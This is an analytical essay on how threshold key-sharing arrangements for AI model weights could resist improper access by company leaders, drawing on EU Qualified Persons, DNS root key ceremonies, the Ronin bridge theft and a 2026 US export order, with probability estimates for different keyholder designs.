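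### The Qualified Person in EU medicines law

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug company may not sell a batch of an authorized medicine in the European Union until a Qualified Person has certified it. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on a replacement in December 2025, but the current directive still applies, and member states need time to write a new one into national law. The European Commission's original proposal for the replacement kept the Qualified Person role.

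Every licensed manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. This person may be an employee, a contractor, or an owner with the right qualifications. The directive requires a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry, and normally at least two years of experience at a licensed manufacturer.

The qualified person at an EU drug manufacturer has the narrow duty of certifying in a register that the company made and checked each batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorization, the license that fixes its ingredients, production method and test limits. Inspectors can ask to see the register for at least five years. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice adds about 20 points to verify, and lets her rely on colleagues' work if she has good reason to trust it. If something unexpected went wrong during production,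 she may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and the company has investigated the problem.

A Qualified Person can lose her career for certifying a bad batch of medicine. EU member states must enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend her as soon as they open proceedings against her. Countries such as Germany can also prosecute individuals who put dangerous medicines on the market. Personal liability discourages hasty approval, whereas equity encourages it by rewarding a keyholder when a product ships on time. But liability could make her too cautious. If she faces no penalty for a wrong refusal, she will tend to refuse in doubtful cases, even when patients are short of the medicine.

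The Qualified Person's protections are weaker than her duties. The company must let her work independently, give her the facilities she needs, and inform the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. But the directive itself does not stop a company with several Qualified Persons from taking a rejected batch to another one, and it does not forbid the company to dismiss her for refusing a batch. The EU's whistleblower directive doesn't protect her in that case either, because it covers reporting a breach and not refusing to approve a batch. By contrast, EU law forbids employers to dismiss or penalize data protection officers, who advise companies on privacy, for doing their job.

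The duty to notify the regulator would be easy to copy. If an AI company had to report a keyholder's departure, and the reason for it, to an outside body the same day, its chief executive would find it harder to disguise a dismissal as normal staff turnover.

There seems to be no public survey of pressure on Qualified Persons comparable to Boeing's, so the lack of known scandals is weak evidence of how often companies pressure them. The clearest failure resulted from a gap in testing, not from pressure. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after NDMA, a probable carcinogen, was found in an ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer. The contamination resulted from a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. For years, Qualified Persons had certified batches that passed every required test, because none of the tests checked for NDMA.

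A keyholder who followed a checklist could make the same mistake with a new kind of model. The checklist would cover the dangers the company knew about when writing it, but the model might have an ability nobody had thought to measure.

A Qualified Person also judges only the medicine, because its safety doesn't depend on who ordered it, while a keyholder for model weights has to judge the person asking too. A company can recall at least part of a bad batch, since many of the tablets will still be in warehouses and pharmacies.

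### The domain name system's key ceremonies

The domain name system is the directory that turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. Since July 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that nobody has tampered with the top level of this directory, called the root zone. The chain of signatures ends at a single master key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps this key. The US company Verisign publishes the root zone.

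The key sits inside tamper-resistant devices that staff never connect to a network. If someone tries to break into one, it can destroy the key, as a volunteer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). PTI keeps the devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. The rules are in ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), and they require at least seven people in four roles:

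- one staff administrator and one staff witness, who together open the safe room
- two staff safe controllers, who open the safes
- three of the site's seven crypto officers, the outside volunteers whose credentials activate the device

Another seven volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backup, and restoring the backup takes five of them. Proposals for model weights involve the same kind of threshold scheme.

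The operator's staff can't be volunteers, and neither can anyone else affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. The exclusions are meant to give the wider internet community confidence in the key. For the same reason, ICANN did not compensate volunteers. Its *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) explains that this was "in order to ensure their independence". At that time, volunteers also paid their own travel costs. PTI now offers them flights, accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs, but no salary.

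IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current crypto officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Iceland. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that the organization deliberately spreads these volunteers around the world to reduce risk, and that they meet only for ceremonies.

The participants in each ceremony follow a written script while the public watches online. A ceremony normally produces three months of signatures. The volunteers watch each step and afterwards attest that the operator followed the procedure, but they do not decide whether the signatures should be made.

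#### What the outsiders add

ICANN says that its combinations of people keep the chance of finding a dishonest group below one in a million, if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. Much of that protection comes from staff rather than the crypto officers. If each of the seven officers independently has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, there is about a one in 270 chance that at least three of them are dishonest. Adding the safe controllers, two for each of two positions, lowers the chance to about one in 28,000. The administrator and the witness account for the rest of the reduction.

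That calculation treats the staff as independent. But they work for related organizations, and an order from the top could reach all four at once. If they all obeyed, only the volunteers would be left to stop it, and the protection would fall from one in a million to one in 270. An AI company whose keyholders were all employees would have the same weakness.

The pandemic exposed a physical limit on the outsiders' power. Each crypto officer holds the key to a safe deposit box, but the box and the credential inside it are kept in the operator's own safe. In March 2020, when the volunteers could not travel, the operator considered using their credentials without them, either by having them send in their keys or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The operator chose the milder option, and four volunteers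 sent in their keys so that staff could stand in for them at the April ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) shows that staff signed for three calendar quarters at once instead of one, which allowed a longer gap before the next ceremony.

The volunteers had consented, and the public could watch the ceremony online, but the episode shows that the operator can relax the rules in an emergency and decide how far. The current rules allow variances in a disaster if management approves and documents them. An AI company with the same clause could declare an emergency and bypass its outside keyholders. Keyholders who kept their shares at home, as the seven backup volunteers do, would be harder to bypass than those whose shares were in the company's safe.

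The operator can also remove volunteers, but its published rules make it hard to single one out. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* makes crypto officers eligible for mandatory retirement after five years. At most one is retired under this rule at each scheduled ceremony, starting with the longest-serving. PTI may also dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year. By January 2014, the operator had not removed any of the original 21 volunteers for untrustworthiness or a conflict of interest, although one had resigned. A fixed order of retirement would make it harder for an AI company to present the removal of a reluctant keyholder as routine.

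The comparison with model weights is weak in two main ways. The volunteers check a procedure that everyone agreed on months ahead, while a keyholder for weights may have an hour to judge an unfamiliar request. Trade secrets would also prevent an AI company from showing most requests to the public, so outsiders could not watch for mistakes.

The other difference is that an AI company could bypass its key holders in secret, by taking the decrypted weights from a running server, whereas the operator could bypass its volunteers only by publicly replacing the old key. If the volunteers refused to cooperate, the operator could create a new master key within 48 hours, but it would have to announce the key, and computers around the world would have to accept it. The rules set aside at least 30 days for this, and any computer that missed the update would stop being able to look up names.

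### How the arrangements compare

| | Boeing's representatives | Qualified Persons | Domain name system volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | Boeing | The drug company | Nobody, apart from travel support |
| To whom they owe the duty | The FAA, while doing its work | The public, through medicines law and its regulators | The wider internet community |
| Who can remove them | Boeing or the FAA | The company, which must tell the regulator; some regulators can suspend them | The operator, under published rules |
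| Is refusal routine? | Yes, when a design or plane does not comply | Yes, when a batch fails | No |
| How clear is the standard? | Published regulations, with judgment on new designs | Detailed limits for each medicine | A written script |

Keyholders can still provide some protection when the company pays them. Boeing's representatives and Qualified Persons are both paid by the company they restrain, and both have a legal duty that overrides its wishes. But Boeing's record suggests that a legal duty is weak protection while the employer controls pay, assignments and furloughs. Nobody seems to have surveyed enough Qualified Persons to show how much better they do.

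The Boeing representative faced pressure over the plane that failed to comply, even though the standard was clear. The standard made the refusal easier to defend, because the representative could cite a rule instead of a feeling. AI safety staff rarely have such a rule. Their formal powers mostly concern whether a risk is acceptable, and reasonable colleagues can disagree about that.

Much of the work could still become routine. A company could write down, for every request, who may ask, which model they may have, where the copy may go, when the access ends and which tests must be done first. A keyholder could then send back incomplete requests every month, as a Qualified Person holds back a drug batch with a missing test result, without anyone treating it as a revolt. She would then have experience refusing requests before she first had to refuse a chief executive.

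Routine requests would also let the company measure how often keyholders approve requests they should refuse, which Boeing could not do. The company could mix in fake requests that break the rules and count how many are approved. If a keyholder wrongly approves one improper request in ten, 20 such tests would catch at least one mistake about 88 percent of the time. The tests would have to come from someone outside the chief executive's control, and they would reveal little about how keyholders would handle a request that meets every written condition but gives a false reason.

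## How many staff keyholders, which ones, and alongside whom

Sending keyholders fake requests could show how often one of them approves something improper, but the safety of the lock depends on how often several do so at once. Nobody has measured this at an AI company, so any calculation has to start from assumed inputs.

### Five staff and one common cause

Suppose five employees hold key shares, and each has a 30 percent chance of giving in to an improper order from the chief executive. If they decide independently, the order would unlock the weights 16.3 percent of the time under a 3-of-5 rule. This combines the chances that exactly three (13.2 percent), exactly four (2.8 percent) or all five (0.2 percent) give in. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the figure falls to 0.24 percent, so if decisions are independent, raising the threshold seems to make improper access very unlikely.

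Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that a common cause, such as an approaching share sale or a leader's popularity, moves all five to agree. The rest of the time they decide independently, as before. The 3-of-5 rule now fails 33.0 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.163) and the 5-of-5 rule 20.2 percent. Adding staff cannot reduce the risk below 20 percent, because the common cause moves the new keyholders too. With ten staff and a threshold of six, the rule fails 23.8 percent of the time.

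Part of the increase occurs because each keyholder now gives in 44 percent of the time overall, instead of 30 percent. But if the overall chance stays at 30 percent and only the tendency to give in together changes, the 3-of-5 rule still fails 21.3 percent of the time and the 5-of-5 rule 20.0 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 20 percent chance of a common cause. If that chance were only 2 percent, the 5-of-5 rule would fail 2.2 percent of the time and the 3-of-5 rule 18.0 percent, and a high threshold would be well worth having. The letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 suggests that common causes are not rare in a crisis, although the signers were not deciding whether to unlock anything.

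Adding an outsider reduces the risk more than adding staff does. If the rule also requires the consent of one independent outsider, who gives in 30 percent of the time, the risk falls to 9.9 percent for 3-of-5 and 6.1 percent for 5-of-5. Requiring her consent multiplies the whole risk by 0.3, including the part that comes from the common cause.

Stricter rules also block more proper requests. If each keyholder independently has a 95 percent chance of approving a proper request in time, a 3-of-5 rule fails 0.12 percent of the time and a 5-of-5 rule fails 22.6 percent. Requiring one particular outsider adds about five percentage points to the first figure, since nobody can stand in for her when she is unavailable. Requiring any two of a panel of three outsiders instead avoids most of that increase.

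| Who must agree | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 staff | 33.0% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 staff | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| 3 of 5 staff and one outsider | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 of 5 staff and one outsider | 6.1% | 26.5% |
| 3 of 5 staff and 2 of 3 outsiders | 7.1% | 0.8% |

The last rule does better than the rule with a single outsider on both measures if the outsiders decide independently of the staff and of one another, and answer as reliably as staff do. If each outsider answers only 80 percent of the time, about 10 percent of proper requests fail under the last rule.

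### One break-in, five signatures

In the first of two real cases, a common cause opened a lock that should have stayed shut. The company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), for its online game Axie Infinity. Customers moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network through a "bridge", which released funds only when five of nine validators, each a computer with its own signing key, signed.

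On March 23, 2022, thieves withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars from the bridge, worth about $622 million according to Fortune (2022). They had started by compromising a single Sky Mavis employee (Ronin, *Back to Building*), which led them to the company's systems and the four validators it ran.

The thieves should not have been able to get the fifth signature, because that validator belonged to a separate organization, the Axie DAO. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the thieves could use it. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a customer couldn't withdraw money.

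Nine keys therefore offered little more protection than one. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. With nine validators, each available 95 percent of the time, the chance of a legitimate withdrawal failing rises from about 0.003 percent to 7.1 percent. Adding validators would lower that chance, and Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months.

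Unlike the validators, which were machines that signed whatever the thieves sent them, a human keyholder might question a request. But a company's staff often use laptops and login systems that one IT department administers. If their key shares are on those laptops, an intruder who controls the administrator's account may be able to get all the shares without asking anyone. Keyholders can avoid this by keeping their shares on separate devices that the company can't manage remotely.

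A threshold should therefore exceed the number of shares that any one organization can use, including through old permissions. Sky Mavis controlled four, one short of the threshold. Outside keyholders should also never let the company sign for them to save time, since the permission may remain in place after it is no longer needed.

### The order of June 2026

The second common cause was a US government order, which would have tended to keep a lock shut. On June 12, Anthropic was ordered to bar every foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its foreign staff lost access too, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirms.

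The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license for any export or transfer of the models, with penalties for violations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The head of the bureau that administers export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

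A second letter on June 26 let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It kept the restrictions on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The order covered access to the models and did not mention key shares. A foreign keyholder might have been able to approve a request, but she couldn't have tested the requested model, and a cautious legal department would probably have told her not to take part. If three of five keyholders had been in her position, the weights might have stayed locked for more than two weeks. Anthropic would also have had a good reason to replace them quickly, with little time to examine the replacements.

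*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. An order would affect a smaller share, because some have since become citizens and US export rules generally do not treat permanent residents as foreign. If that share were 40 percent and the company chose five keyholders without regard to nationality, the order would have a 32 percent chance of affecting at least three of them.

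A company could choose the five keyholders so that no single government can exclude more than two of them, although choosing by citizenship might break US discrimination law. If two were excluded, the remaining three would all have to agree. Outside keyholders could also be excluded. The June order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, so a panel as international as the volunteers who guard the internet's master key would have lost most of its members that evening.

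A high threshold helps protect against a theft like Ronin's, but it makes an order like this one more disruptive. The company can reduce this conflict by adding keyholders instead of raising the threshold, and by choosing people who are unlikely to all be affected by the same event.

### Which employees

| Candidates | What they add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Knowledge of contracts and of the company's other commitments | They report to the person the lock may have to stop |
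| Security engineers | They can check whether an emergency is real | They may also run the servers that hold decrypted weights |
| Safety staff | They know what a model can do | They are few, and leaders can remove several at once |
| Elected representatives | Dismissing one would be conspicuous | Voters may all support the chief executive |
| Staff drawn by lot | Leaders can't choose them | Many would know little about the request |
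| Former employees | They have no job to lose | Their knowledge ages, and they may own shares |

Executives are the keyholders who protect least against insider capture. Giving one executive a key share does little harm if the threshold is high enough, and an executive may know about an obligation to a customer that nobody else would mention. But the rules should never count the approval of anyone making the request, or two executives could ask for the weights and supply two of the three required approvals.

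Security engineers would have been the most useful keyholders in the 2 a.m. emergency described earlier, because they could see the alerts. But some of them can also copy weights from a running server, which makes them less dependent on the other keyholders' consent. The company should therefore choose engineers who investigate incidents over those who administer the model servers.

Safety staff know the models and usually care about misuse, but the case for giving them every share is weak. They tend to work in small teams under the same managers, and OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff at about the same time in October 2026. They may also agree with one another too much, and if most of them think a new model should not exist, they could refuse proper requests together. One or two safety researchers among five keyholders would supply the knowledge without that risk.

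Elections would give keyholders a mandate from their colleagues. Brookings suggests that researchers could elect a representative to the board or form a works council, a body of elected employees that advises management. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends including as many kinds of worker as possible, from top engineers to support staff. It also warns that employees can't be relied on to act in the public interest, especially when a small elite stands to gain a lot of money.

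An election reflects what most staff think at the time. At OpenAI in November 2023, staff would almost certainly have elected people who wanted Altman back. If 30 percent of a company's staff distrust the chief executive and each of five seats is filled by simple majority, those employees may win none. Drawing the five keyholders by lot would pick at least two of them 47 percent of the time, and two are enough to block a request under a 4-of-5 rule.

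Choosing keyholders by lot also prevents a leader from cultivating them in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. *Shared Code* points to Belgium's permanent citizens' council as a successful assembly, though a keyholder may have an hour to decide rather than the weeks such bodies have. A salesperson who has never seen a model's test results would have to trust whoever explained them to her. The company could draw from a list of people with some technical knowledge, but then whoever writes the list has some of the power that the lot was meant to remove.

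The company should also draw keyholders from the list by lot for a term, not give everyone on it a share. If 30 people each held a share and any three could open the weights, a chief executive could ask them one after another. If each had the same independent 30 percent chance of giving in, the chief executive would find three willing people 99.8 percent of the time. Drawing new names for each request would prevent this only if hardware enforced the draw, because a plain 3-of-30 scheme accepts any three shares.

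Former employees who hold keys can refuse to use them without risking their salary or next promotion. But they may still own shares they can't sell, have joined a rival or resent their old boss, and they have no firsthand knowledge of models trained since they left. Some of these problems are manageable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes restrictions that continue after employment for people with the most sensitive access. A company could also let a keyholder who resigns finish her term as an outsider, so that leaders couldn't take away her key by driving her out.

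A reasonable group of five would have an incident investigator, two safety researchers from different teams and two employees drawn by lot from a vetted list, with no executives. This is a judgment about who would know enough and have different reasons to give in to pressure, though all five would still have the same employer.

### Terms of the job

A company could replace a keyholder's equity with cash or with shares in a fund that owns many companies. It would have to do this before appointing the keyholder. For Anthropic, buying out the unvested stock of five average employees would cost roughly $80 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Some employees would turn down the job because they expect the shares to rise, so those who accept may care less about the company's success. That could make them better keyholders or more inclined to withhold approval needlessly.

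Paying a keyholder in cash instead of shares does not stop her from caring about colleagues who still own shares, and it takes away her financial reason to refuse a criminal request. Losing that reason seems acceptable because ordinary commercial requests are far more common than criminal ones.

A keyholder who wants reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it, as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do. A single two-year term with no renewal would remove that reason. If the five keyholders' terms end at evenly spaced times, one leaves about every five months, and the others have time to learn who the newcomer is.

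Fixed terms also let a leader replace keyholders by waiting for their terms to end. A chief executive who names the successors can have three keyholders of his own choosing within about 15 months without dismissing anyone. The power to appoint therefore matters more than the length of the term. A company that draws successors by lot, or lets outsiders choose them, can use short terms safely.

After her term ends, a keyholder may have to work under a manager whose request she refused. German law addresses a similar problem for members of works councils. During their term, an employer can normally dismiss them only for serious misconduct, and only if the council or a labor court consents. They remain protected against ordinary dismissal for a year afterwards. A company elsewhere could write the same protections into a keyholder's contract.

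**Removal.** Re-sharing the key should require the consent of people the chief executive doesn't employ. If the company has to act before they can, for instance because it suspects a keyholder of selling secrets, it can suspend her immediately without endangering the weights, as long as the threshold stays the same and nobody replaces her yet.

Suspending a keyholder who refused a request doesn't help the chief executive, because three of the remaining four must still agree. Outsiders could then take a week to hear both sides before allowing a replacement. If OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had been keyholders, this rule would have let the company immediately keep them away from its secrets without appointing a new majority.

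Keyholders would be obvious targets for spies. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technical jobs in the United States. Gekker and colleagues want companies to check finances and foreign contacts, and to repeat the checks periodically or when someone's access changes. They also warn that overly strict rules slow research and can create single points of failure.

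Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, with the deepest checks for "custodians" of the weights. Their draft aims at RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the best-equipped states. They doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to reach that level without government help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* adds that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate insider risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

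California law is one obstacle to investigating staff keyholders in secret. If an outside firm investigates an employee, the employer must disclose the nature of the inquiry, and the employee can ask for a copy of the report. Just Security describes this as a problem for counterintelligence, because a suspected spy could learn what investigators know. The same right also protects an honest keyholder, since a company that wanted to remove her on a pretext would have to show her the report if she asked.

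Just Security proposes that federal agencies help with vetting and give companies only a recommendation about access. That would keep secrets safer, but it would give the government influence over who may hold a key. The June order shows how broadly a government may exclude people, and a keyholder it rejected for undisclosed reasons could not respond to them.

Monitoring for insider threats could also count refusals against a keyholder. The US standards text that Thiergart and colleagues build on lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers" among the warning signs of insider crime, and a keyholder who has refused her chief executive twice might fit that description. Under the draft, risk indicators can lead to suspension, so someone outside the company should review any suspension that follows a refusal.

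Ordinary vetting screens for loyalty to another country, but insider capture comes from loyalty to the company's leaders. Vetting for keyholders would therefore have to cover whether the chief executive personally recruited them, lent them money or invested in a relative's business.

Like Boeing's representatives, keyholders need a written standard to cite when they refuse a request. The standard should require them to refuse any request that breaks the company's written conditions. For dangers the conditions don't cover, it could let any keyholder demand a 24-hour delay and a written explanation. A delay is easier to justify than a refusal and often gives enough time to discover a lie.

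The standard should also limit repeated requests. If five keyholders each give in 30 percent of the time and decide independently each time, a chief executive who asks five times has a 59 percent chance of getting three approvals at least once. The real figure is probably lower because people who refuse once usually have lasting reasons, but persistence also wears people down. Anyone who asks again should therefore have to mention the earlier refusals and explain what has changed.

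Emergencies need a separate rule. According to the standards text that Thiergart and colleagues quote, organizations should consider the danger of requiring two people's approval when safety requires an immediate response. A company could let two keyholders approve a logged session that ends within hours, but still require the full group to approve copying the weights.

### Staff alone, staff with outsiders, and staff as advisers

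Thiergart and colleagues allow the whole quorum to be company staff. Their draft requires two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them a custodian with the deepest vetting, and says that cryptography or software workflows should enforce this. It also suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair can't easily collude. Approval by two employees is a sensible defense against a spy or a stolen account, since staff have good reason to cooperate when their employer is the target, but it is much less useful against the company's own leaders.

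Staff may be the only practical keyholders for frequent requests, such as loading a released model onto the company's own servers. Outsiders who had to approve 20 of these requests a week would soon stop reading them. The case for including outsiders is strongest for rare and dangerous steps, such as sending a copy of the weights outside the company or running a model without guardrails.

For those steps, staff could be a required part of the quorum, which is cryptographically simple to arrange. In the earlier example, the key was 7 and all arithmetic was modulo 17. A dealer can split 7 into two random-looking pieces, such as 15 and 9, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. The dealer then shares the 15 among five employees with a threshold of three, and the 9 among three outsiders with a threshold of two. Neither group can learn anything about the key without the other.

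Putting all eight people into one pool is less safe than giving each group its own threshold. With a threshold of five, the five employees could open the weights alone. A threshold of six would require at least one outsider, but if a common cause led all five employees to agree, a dishonest chief executive would need only one of the three outsiders. Under the assumptions above, improper requests would succeed 14.0 percent of the time with one pool and 7.1 percent with separate thresholds.

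The advantage of outsiders shrinks if they learn everything from the staff. Suppose a single outsider gives in 30 percent of the time when the staff are honest, but 60 percent of the time when a common cause has swayed all the staff and they vouch for the request. An improper request then succeeds 15.9 percent of the time instead of 9.9 percent. A panel of three outsiders doesn't help if all three hear the same story. Outsiders need their own access to test results and open incidents, or at least the right to question employees whom the chief executive did not pick.

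This arrangement also gives staff a veto over outsiders. If the outside keyholders were government officials, employees could refuse a request that the government supported and the company's leaders were too afraid to oppose. But three employees could block a proper request, so the standard for refusal has to apply to them too.

In the third arrangement, outsiders hold all the shares and staff only advise them. Leaders gain less by dismissing an adviser, because dismissal doesn't change who holds the key, and advisers can give their opinions in private. The company could choose advisers for their deep knowledge of the model without asking whether they would oppose the chief executive in public. *Shared Code* describes two bodies that could decide: a council of experts and members of the public, and an outside organization with a "golden share" that lets it stop specific violations of a company's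 mission.

However, outsiders who rely on staff advice can fail for the same reason as the staff. Suppose three of five outsiders must approve a request. Each gives in to an improper request 20 percent of the time when the advice is honest, and 60 percent when the staff have given in and recommend approval. If the staff give in 20 percent of the time, an improper request succeeds 18.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for staff alone and 7.1 percent for staff with an independent panel.

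Advisers also can't stop anything. An employee who knows an emergency is false must persuade people who may never have met her, perhaps while a senior executive is telling them the opposite. If the outsiders are slow or tend to defer to the company, her knowledge has no effect. She needs a direct line to them that management can't close, and a rule that talking to them is part of her job.

The right arrangement for a company depends on the outsiders it can find. If they have technical knowledge, their own access to information and a rota for emergencies, staff can advise on most matters and hold a required share only for the most dangerous steps. If the outsiders are part-time trustees who first hear of a model when someone asks them to unlock it, staff also need the power to refuse.
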